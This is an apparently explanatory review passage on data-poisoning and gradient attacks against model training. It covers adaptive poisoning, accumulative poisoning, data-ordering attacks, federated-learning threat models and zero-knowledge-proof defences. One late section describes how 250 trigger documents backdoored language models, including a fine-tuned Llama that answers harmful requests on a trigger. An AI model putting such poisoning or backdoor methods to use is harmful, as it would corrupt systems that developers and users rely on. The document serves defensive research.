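Adam prevents the enormous step in the last row, which could make SGD diverge. But it normalises the gradient only after the server has averaged all the messages, so a false gradient long enough to reverse the average still makes Adam move uphill at its usual speed. A poisoner who can't produce a gradient longer than 50 doesn't reverse the average, so Adam continues downhill at full speed, without the slowdown that SGD would suffer.

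In the experiments, false gradients defeated Adam, but these poisons didn't defeat it on the main network. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the poisons' failure to Adam's normalisation, which keeps training from diverging as abruptly as it can with SGD. It is also plausible, but untested, that the poisoned gradients were too short to reverse the average. Measuring their lengths and directions during training would settle this.

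Poison can still slow Adam by making the gradient less steady. Suppose the honest gradient is 1 and the poison adds 3 to the average on one step and subtracts 3 on the next. The combined gradient then alternates between 4 and −2. Its mean is still 1, but its mean square is 10, so Adam's typical step shrinks to 1/√10, or about a third, of its normal size. It is also unknown whether the actual poisons worked this way.

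A server could normalise each worker's message before combining them. In signSGD, each worker sends only the sign of the gradient for each parameter. If 99 honest workers send +1 and one attacker sends −1, the total is 98, and the attacker cannot lower it further. In *SignSGD* (2022), models trained this way still learned to classify handwritten digits with more than 30% malicious workers, although accuracy fell as their share grew. When honest workers' signs are almost evenly split, a few attackers can still change the sign of the total.

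Adam doesn't protect against all data poisoning either. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* reports that a ResNet-18 trained on its altered images had an average accuracy of 12.2% across nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, including some with Adam. The whole training set was poisoned in that attack, so Adam had no gradients from clean examples to follow. The poison worked by teaching the network false associations and didn't need unusually large gradients.

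Gradient ascent poison did not reduce the main network's accuracy to chance level with SGD either, so only the "a little is enough" attack provides evidence that Adam prevented a collapse.

### Getting past Multi-Krum

Bouaziz and colleagues also measured how often Multi-Krum kept the poisoned images' gradients, again with its tolerance set to 10%:

| Poison | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 |
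|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Orthogonal gradient | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| "A little is enough" | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

With this tolerance, Multi-Krum keeps 88 of 100 messages, so up to α = 0.10 it kept the "a little is enough" poisons slightly more often than the average message. The gradient version of this attack is designed to produce gradients that look ordinary, and the poisoner had found valid images whose gradients did too.

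At α = 0.05, these images drastically reduced the network's accuracy. But Bouaziz and colleagues point out that getting past the filter doesn't guarantee damage. Multi-Krum keeps 88 gradients, so one poisoned gradient of ordinary length makes up only about 1% of the update, and it may do little unless it points in a harmful direction. Multi-Krum made training more robust overall but slightly lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

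The selection rates are averages over all epochs and runs, including the period after a network has collapsed, when honest gradients may look quite different. The rates while the network was still learning could have been higher or lower than these averages.

### Limits on the images

To test how much the feasible set matters, Bouaziz and colleagues repeated the "a little is enough" attack on SGD with three sets of permitted images. The largest set allowed any colour values, including negative ones. The next allowed all valid images, as in the main experiment. The smallest allowed only valid images close to a real one. The attack became less effective with each restriction.

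This pattern is expected if the poisoner is limited mainly by the range of gradients that permitted images can produce, since larger pixel values generally lead to larger features and so to larger gradients. It also means that checking the data helps. In the main experiment, the attacker could use any label and the images did not have to resemble anything, so a person reviewing the data might reject many of them.

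It is unclear how strict the smallest set was. As printed, its definition limits the total change across an image's 3,072 colour values to 32 brightness levels. That would allow almost no change, such as one value changing by 32 levels or 32 values changing by one level each. But the search enforces its limits by clipping each value separately, which would fit a limit of 32 levels per value much better. That would still be four times the limit Fowl and colleagues used for their altered images.

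### Stopping before the collapse

A developer can check a model's accuracy on separate validation images after each epoch and keep the best version. Bouaziz and colleagues found that this early stopping limits the damage from poisoning. It helps because the poisoned network learns something useful before it collapses, whereas a network under a gradient attack with plain averaging never learns anything useful.

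The main test results already reflect the benefit of saving earlier versions of the network, since they come from the version with the best validation accuracy. Even so, 1% contamination significantly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with SGD. The claim that 1% poison can reduce a network to random guessing applies to the network at the end of training. A developer who saves earlier versions would lose less accuracy, but would need clean validation images, and the attack would still prevent any further progress.

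### The vision transformer

Bouaziz and colleagues trained the transformer with Adam because developers usually train transformers with Adam or similar methods. They found that Adam does not always protect against this kind of poisoning. Gradient ascent and orthogonal poisons brought the transformer down to chance level when α was high enough. "A little is enough" only slowed its learning, although it had been the most harmful of the three on the main network with SGD.

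Reversing the average gradient is much easier when α is high. The poisoned gradients must be more than 99 times as long as the honest one at α = 0.01, but only more than 1.5 times as long at α = 0.4. Once they reverse the average, Adam takes full steps uphill. By the same reasoning, the main network should also collapse under Adam at high α, but Bouaziz and colleagues report no such collapse. The type of network therefore seems to matter, for reasons that are still unclear.

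These attacks also needed more poison than the successful attack on the main network, and poisoning 40% of every batch is much less realistic than poisoning 1%. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Naturally Makes Data Poisons* (Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, called these attacks far less successful, but the published version omits the word "far".

### Equal severity, unequal success

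At 1% contamination with plain averaging, the three gradient attacks kept the main network at chance level with both SGD and Adam. Poisoning reduced it to chance level in only one of these six combinations of attack and optimizer, and did so in three of four runs. Poisoning therefore matched gradient attacks in its worst result but produced that result much less often.

The network collapsed in three of four runs, which is enough to show that such an attack is possible, but four runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it works. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. The weights, the poison's starting images and the data split all changed between runs, so the results also don't show which of them kept the fourth network from collapsing.

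Averages can be misleading when some runs collapse and others don't. For example, if three runs end at 10% accuracy and the fourth at 65%, the average is about 24%, which none of the networks had. Listing every run would be more informative than an average with error bars. A developer who can train several times might also keep a run that didn't collapse.

The main network is weak by current standards. It reaches 67% accuracy without an attack, compared with 95% for the ResNet-18 that Lu, Kamath and Yu attacked with fixed poison. The experiment still shows that poisoning can ruin a neural network, because a fall from 67% to 10% is a complete failure for any classifier, but the network's weakness makes the result hard to generalise. The network has no normalisation layers, which many modern networks use to keep signals between layers at a steady size, and which might prevent the weights from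 growing uncontrollably.

Gradient clipping, a common technique that shortens any update above a chosen length, might also prevent divergence. The SGD experiments tested neither clipping nor a range of smaller step sizes. With clipping, a long poisoned gradient could still change the direction of the average, as it can with Adam, but it could no longer cause a very large step. If clipping stopped the attack, the 1% result would mostly reflect a weakness of SGD without such protection.

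The low success rate may also understate what a poisoner could do, because one who searched directly for the most harmful permitted images, instead of imitating existing gradient attacks, might succeed more often.

### Related attacks since 2024

No independent group appears to have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. The 2025 journal version added the XOR test and kept the CIFAR-10 results tables from 2024.

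The attack by Li and colleagues provides some indirect support. They also used gradient inversion, but chose their poison before training. The model they attacked was trained with Adadelta, which, like Adam, scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Accuracy still fell by about nine points in most conditions, so this scaling didn't stop the poison from doing harm. In one run, with poison labelled as the digit 6, accuracy stayed at 86–87% for four epochs and then rose abruptly to about 94–95% in the fifth.

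El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested a poisoner who can't alter images at all and can only change the labels of some examples at each step. El-Mhamdi is also an author of the gradient-inversion study, so this is a follow-up by part of the same team. Their attacker knows the current parameters and the honest gradient G. For a single-layer classifier, G has one row, G_c, for each class c. Relabelling an image x from its true class y to class c changes the dot product between the average gradient and G by

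(G_y · x − G_c · x) / N

where N is the batch size. The attacker wants this dot product to be as low as possible, so they pick the class with the largest G_c · x. Honest training is lowering the score of that class for this image more than any other, and the false label pushes it back up.

For example, suppose G_c · x is 0.2 for "cat", 0.1 for "ship" and −0.5 for the true label, "dog". Changing the label to "cat" lowers the dot product by 0.7/N, and changing it to "ship" lowers it by 0.6/N. The attacker finds the label change that lowers the dot product most for each image they control, then makes the most harmful of these changes that their budget allows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other choice of labels within the budget lowers the dot product further at that step under plain averaging, but a series of such steps is not necessarily the most harmful attack over a whole training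 run.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with six runs per setting. The label-flipping attack generally did more damage than changing the same number of labels at random. It also worked on a two-layer network when the server combined gradients by taking a trimmed mean or the median for each parameter, and its damage approached that of the "a little is enough" gradient attack. False labels on real images produce gradients similar enough to honest ones that these aggregators don't remove their effect.

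However, the comparison favours the label attack in two ways. First, it matches the share of labels changed to the share of clients sending false gradients, but a poisoner who changes 20% of all labels may control 40% of the examples and choose the most damaging half to change. Second, the gradient attack used a fixed shift of three standard deviations, and a smaller shift could have done more damage against the trimmed mean in these tests. That aggregator dropped the ten highest and ten lowest of 100 values for each parameter, so with a shift this large it would remove almost all the false values from ten or fewer attackers.

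## How much depends on the attacker's access

Bouaziz and colleagues gave their poisoner advantages that few real attackers have. The poisoner acts at every training step, sees the current weights, and holds data from the same source as the training set. They say future work should weaken all of these assumptions, along with the poisoner's wide choice of images. No one appears to have rerun their attack under weaker assumptions, so the evidence about attackers with less access comes from other attacks.

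### Attacking for only part of training

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks on a model that already works well and keeps learning from new data, as a recommendation system does. The operator monitors the model's accuracy and stops training if it falls, so gradual damage would be caught before it did much harm. The attacker therefore first prepares the model over some time, without lowering its accuracy much, and then ruins it in a single step with a "trigger batch".

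A training step on the trigger batch changes the loss on validation images by about

−γ (g_val · g_trigger)

where γ is the step size and the two gradients come from the validation images and the trigger batch. Normally these gradients point in similar directions, so the loss falls. During the preparation phase, the attacker alters the images in each incoming batch so that their gradient does two jobs. Part of it resembles the batch's normal gradient, which keeps accuracy up. The rest moves the parameters to a place where the dot product is lower, and preferably negative. A step on the trigger batch then raises the loss, even if every image in that batch is clean.

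The smallest two-layer network, which predicts θ₁θ₂x, shows how two models with the same outputs can change very differently after training on the same example. With parameters (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), it predicts 1 for x = 1. After one training step on the example x = 1, y = 1.1 with step size 0.1, the prediction rises to 1.02 in the first model and to 2 in the second. A gradient attacker can move the parameters from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), but a poisoner can't, because when the two parameters are equal, every example changes them by the same amount. A poisoner has more control over the parameters in larger networks, but still not full control.

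Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs before attacking it. The attacker knew the current weights and could change each pixel value only slightly. They also simulated federated learning, where the attacker alters gradients instead of images. Zhu, Guo and colleagues later repeated the attack on images while testing a defence (*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, 2023). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

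| Study | What the attacker altered | Before the attack | After preparation | After the trigger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Every image in each attacked batch | 83.4 | 81.2 | 70.1 |
| Pang and colleagues | One image in ten | 83.4 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| Pang and colleagues | One gradient in 100 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 27.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Images | 86.3 | 75.7 | 50.4 |

Pang and colleagues' most prominent result, the fall in accuracy from 82% to 28% in one step, therefore comes from false gradients. In their tests with altered images, accuracy never fell below 66%, and the largest drop in a single step was about 12 percentage points. In some of those tests, they also raised the momentum setting of the victim's optimizer from 0.9 to 1.1 during the preparation phase, which a data poisoner can't do.

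In these experiments, one false gradient in 100 did far more harm than altering every image. The gap is much wider than the attackers' best results in the study by Bouaziz and colleagues suggest. The limit on pixel changes probably explains part of the difference, since their poisoning attack weakened too when the images had to stay close to real ones. Their poisoner also had 50 epochs to do damage, while the accumulative attack has to succeed before the monitor reacts.

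Accumulative poisoning takes little computation. Pang and colleagues report 2.47 seconds per batch, compared with 2.33 for a simpler attack that lowers accuracy as much as possible at each step. Both attacks adjusted the images for only ten rounds, whereas some privacy attacks need thousands of rounds to invert one gradient.

### Defences against accumulative poisoning

Gradient clipping works well against an attacker who relies on one very harmful batch. In the federated simulation by Pang and colleagues, such a batch cut accuracy to 10% without clipping, but only to 72% when the server clipped gradients to length 10. If the attacker prepared the model first, a clean trigger batch still cut accuracy to 21–34% under the same clipping, because a short step in the wrong direction was enough to damage the model. Clipping to length 0.1 kept accuracy above 76%, but clipping also slows honest training.

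They also tried four anomaly detectors, which flag images that produce unusual internal features in the model. All four scored the images from the preparation phase as more normal than those from the simpler attack.

Clipping did better against altered images. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy after the trigger batch was 75% with clipping and 50% without it. This matters for the 1% result of Bouaziz and colleagues because their network diverged under SGD without clipping. Accuracy with adversarial training was also 75%, but adversarial training lowered accuracy to 77% even when all the data were clean.

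Zhu and colleagues' defence compares the current model's output on each new image with that of an older version. Access to the current weights makes adaptive poisoning strong, but because the attacker designs the poison for those weights, the two versions tend to disagree more about poisoned images than about clean ones. The defence then adjusts the suspicious images to undo some of the poison. Accuracy ended at 77% under attack and stayed at 85% on clean data. An attacker who knows about this check can keep the disagreement small, but this weakens the attack. In the paper's tests, the strictest limit on disagreement reduced the accuracy drop caused by the trigger batch from 30 points to about 5.

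An operator can also restore a saved version of the model after a collapse. But a version saved during the preparation phase may already be sensitive to the trigger batch. Its accuracy would look normal, so the operator would need to restore a version from before the attack began.

### Was the 2024 attack the first of its kind?

Bouaziz and colleagues describe their attack as the first availability attack on a neural network through data poisoning. They discuss a 2023 attack by Yiyong Liu and colleagues but set it aside because it needed to poison at least 80% of the data and did less damage than gradient attacks. They don't cite earlier work on accumulative poisoning, in which a poisoner could see a network's weights and choose new images during training.

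The earlier work doesn't refute the claim to be first if an availability attack has to reduce the model to guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. With altered images, Pang and colleagues' networks were still at least 66% accurate, and Zhu and colleagues' were about 50% accurate. The claim would be doubtful under a looser definition that only requires making a service unusable, since a sudden fall from 86% to 50% would do that to many services.

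The claim also needs the condition that the poison is a small part of the data, because Fowl and colleagues had already reduced networks to below chance level in 2021 by altering the whole training set. Bouaziz and colleagues later reduced a network to chance level with valid images that made up only 1% of each batch.

### Attacking without seeing the weights

An attacker who controls how data is selected during training can do severe damage without seeing the model or altering any example. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers malicious code in the software or storage system that supplies the data. Stochastic gradient descent relies on random batches, but developers rarely check that they are random.

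A model with one parameter shows why the order of training examples matters. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − x)², half the examples are 0 and half are 1, and the step size is 0.1. In random order, θ stays fairly close to 0.5. If training uses fifty 0s and then fifty 1s, θ ends at about 0.995, close to where training on 1s alone would leave it. Over one pass through the data, the effect of the order is proportional to the square of the step size when steps are small, so a larger step size gives an attacker who controls the order more influence.

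The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, so they train their own smaller network on the same data as it passes through. After the first epoch, they reorder the examples by the smaller network's loss, for instance from lowest to highest. The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent, with batches of 32. CIFAR-100 contains images in 100 classes, and AGNews contains news articles in four.

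| Dataset | No attack | Whole batches reordered | Examples rearranged between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78–80 | 26–31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51–54 | 18–31 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 90–92 | 57–89 |

The ranges cover four ways of ordering the data. When the attacker rearranged individual images, the best accuracy came from the first epoch, before the attack had started. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. The CIFAR-10 network used Adam, so Adam doesn't protect against this attack either. Reordering the batches in the tenth epoch alone still left accuracy about three points lower at epoch 100.

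Shumailov and colleagues also used clean images to imitate poisoned ones. They computed the gradient of a batch containing a backdoor trigger, drew 300 random batches of clean images, and used the one with the most similar gradient. One such backdoor worked on an average of 91% of test images when the attacker had access to the weights, and on 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size, when the attacker had only a substitute model.

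Despite these results, an ordinary poisoner may still need the weights. The attacker here alters no examples but controls the content of every batch, while a poisoner with α = 0.01 controls one example in 100. Ranking examples by difficulty also takes much less information than matching a gradient. A substitute network can identify difficult images even if its architecture is different, but its gradients are computed for its own parameters. Even two networks with the same architecture can have very different gradients for the same image if their starting weights differ.

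Fixed poison designed for one network sometimes does almost no harm to another, though some transferred well in tests by Lu and colleagues. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest trying their attack with a substitute model, but the outcome is hard to predict.

### Holding similar data

The attacker needs their own data to estimate the honest gradient, g. For the gradient attack with α = 0.01, the estimate is accurate enough to make training increase the loss if its error is less than half the length of g. Suppose g has length 1 and the gradient of a single example is typically a distance of 10 from it. Averaging over 400 examples from the right source reduces the error to about 0.5, so the attacker needs only several hundred examples.

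More examples don't help an attacker if they come from a different source than the training data. An attacker with only daytime photographs can estimate their gradient very precisely and still misjudge the gradient for a training set that includes night scenes. Bouaziz and colleagues tested only attackers with data from the same source as the training set, and they propose testing attackers with data from a different source or no data at all.

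An attacker may be able to collect suitable data during training. The attacker that Shumailov and colleagues describe starts with no data and copies the data that passes through in the first epoch. In federated learning, corrupt clients usually have genuine data of their own, but it may differ a lot from other clients' data. Pang and colleagues found that drawing new validation images during the preparation phase made little difference to the attack, but those images still came from the same source as the training data.

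### Which systems give attackers this access

Most large models train on data collected beforehand. Someone who posts poisoned images or documents online is therefore a fixed poisoner, who doesn't see the weights during training and can't replace the examples once the developer has copied them.

Platforms that keep retraining on user data give an attacker more opportunities, because users can submit new examples after each update and watch how the model's behaviour changes. They usually see the model's outputs but not its weights, and they don't know which examples will share a batch. If an operator published the weights of each new version, an attacker would come closer to the access that Bouaziz and colleagues assume. The attacker could then prepare poison for the latest version, though the weights would keep changing between releases.

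Federated learning sends the weights to participants, but when the participants are phones, each one rarely receives them. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the server selects only a small fraction of clients in each round, and that the model a phone uses for predictions is separate from the one in training, so querying it reveals nothing about the current weights. If the attacker controls 0.1% of all clients and the server picks 50 at random each round, the attacker sees the weights in about one round in 20. To see them in half the rounds, the attacker would need about 1.4% of all clients, or 14 million phones for an app with a billion users.

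Shejwalkar and colleagues reject adaptive poisoning with access to the weights as a realistic threat in federated learning. An attacker has to break into the phone's software to get the weights, and can then do more harm by sending false gradients than by poisoning the data. This objection is strong when the server accepts any update a phone returns. It fails if the server requires proof that the phone computed its update correctly, because an attacker who can read the weights may then be able to alter only the data.

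Federated learning among banks or hospitals gives participants much more access, since there are at most about a hundred of them and every one takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning had no effect in this setting, even with plain averaging. But the poisoners they tested only flipped labels and never saw the model, so the result is weak evidence about a dishonest participant who designs new poison in each round.

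### How much of the data an attacker could control

Bouaziz and colleagues tested contamination levels of 1% and above on images. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that in federated learning on phones, an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients to poison data and 0.01% to alter gradients.

The argument is mainly about cost. For an app with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at about $25 each. The attacker would then have to break into the phones' software, avoid detection, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A criminal with that many compromised phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An employee of the company might reach a much larger share of clients, but could probably control the server too.

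Attackers can do noticeable harm even with these shares of clients. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, gradient attackers with 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% under plain averaging, while poisoners with 0.1% lowered it to 81.4%. With robust aggregators, attackers with 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also very effective against poisoners, who could otherwise use up to 100 times as much as an average client.

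Bouaziz and colleagues argue that the share could be far above a fraction of a percent when anyone can contribute data. Besides the estimates for Twitter bots, they cite reports of campaigns with as many as two million people, each of whom might run tens of accounts. They also mention a Reddit group whose members post consecutive numbers. Some members posted more than 160,000 times, often enough that GPT-3's vocabulary included a username as a single unit.

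Much of this disagreement depends on whether the operator can keep out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume so, and say that an operator who can't should fix that problem before using federated learning. A developer who collects text from the open web can't keep fake accounts out. Still, the number of fake accounts doesn't determine their share of the training data, since bots may post little of what a developer keeps. In the Reddit example, a few people affected a model without meaning to, but their posts were a minute fraction of the data.

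Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave a more direct estimate in 2023, arguing that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. This would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for training language models. At that level, about three in four batches of 100 examples would contain no poison. The attack of Bouaziz and colleagues puts poison in every batch, so its results at 1% don't show what would happen when most batches contain none.

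### A few hundred documents in a language model

For backdoors, the attacker's share of the data may hardly matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to backdoor models of every size, even though the larger models trained on proportionally more text. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

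Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words or word fragments. The trained models wrote gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attackers chose the documents before training, without using the model's weights, so this attack needs far less access than gradient inversion.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

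Souly and colleagues call the gibberish attack "denial of service", but it isn't an availability attack in the sense used here, because the model remains useful to everyone who doesn't type the trigger. The attackers want it to remain useful, since a model that failed on ordinary text would expose the attack.

The two aims also differ greatly in difficulty. A rare trigger phrase almost never appears in clean documents, so training on them does little to undo the poison's effect. This probably helps explain why adding clean data made so little difference. An availability attack has to change the model's behaviour on ordinary text, which training on clean data reinforces at every step. To hold the largest model at a bad set of parameters with the same share of poison, the poisoned text's average gradient would have to be about 600,000 times as long as the clean text's and point the opposite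 way. If the attacker chose a common word as the trigger, the fault would affect more users, but the clean data would also counteract it more often.

Clean data can still weaken a backdoor after the poisoning ends. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly reduced how often the trigger worked. They didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that developers usually add later.

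### What proof of honest computation prevents

Boudou and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the information behind it. Each worker first commits to a dataset by publishing a digital seal that prevents later changes. With every update, the worker then proves to the server, without showing it the data, that the update follows from the sealed data and that the data lie within a permitted range.

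This rules out false gradients, so a gradient attacker has to become a data poisoner. How much safety the proofs add depends on how much less harm the poisoner can do:

- In the convex systems that Farhadkhani and colleagues studied in 2022, both attackers can bring the model to the same targets, so proofs alone add almost nothing.
- With a good robust aggregator, proofs improve the worst-case guarantee on training loss by at most a constant factor for a large class of problems. They can reduce the error on new data by more than that when attackers make up at least a third of the workers.
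- For the neural networks in the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues, proofs would have replaced an attack that always succeeded under plain averaging with one that succeeded only in some settings.

Making workers commit to their data in advance limits an attacker more than that last comparison suggests. The adaptive attack of Bouaziz and colleagues makes new poisoned images at every step, which a worker can't do once its dataset is fixed. That worker can only use fixed poison, which has so far done much less damage to neural networks when most of the data are clean. The permitted range of pixel values also matters, because widening it made the adaptive attack stronger.

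The proof also has to cover how each worker selects examples. Otherwise, a worker who sees the current weights could seal a large, varied dataset and choose the most harmful examples from it at each step, while still computing every gradient correctly. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers verify the source of the randomness used to select batches. In this setting, the server could supply the random numbers and require proof that the worker used them.

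Systems that learn from a continuous stream of new data can't seal all of it before training starts. They could instead require workers to commit to each batch before receiving the latest weights. A poisoner would then have to craft examples using slightly outdated weights, but weights often change little from one step to the next, so the delay might have to be long to make much difference.

Proofs of this kind can't establish that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat, or that a user's stated opinion is sincere. Boudou and colleagues therefore advise combining them with training methods that tolerate poisoned data. Limits on how much each participant may contribute would also help, since proofs don't stop an attacker from submitting a very large dataset or opening thousands of accounts.
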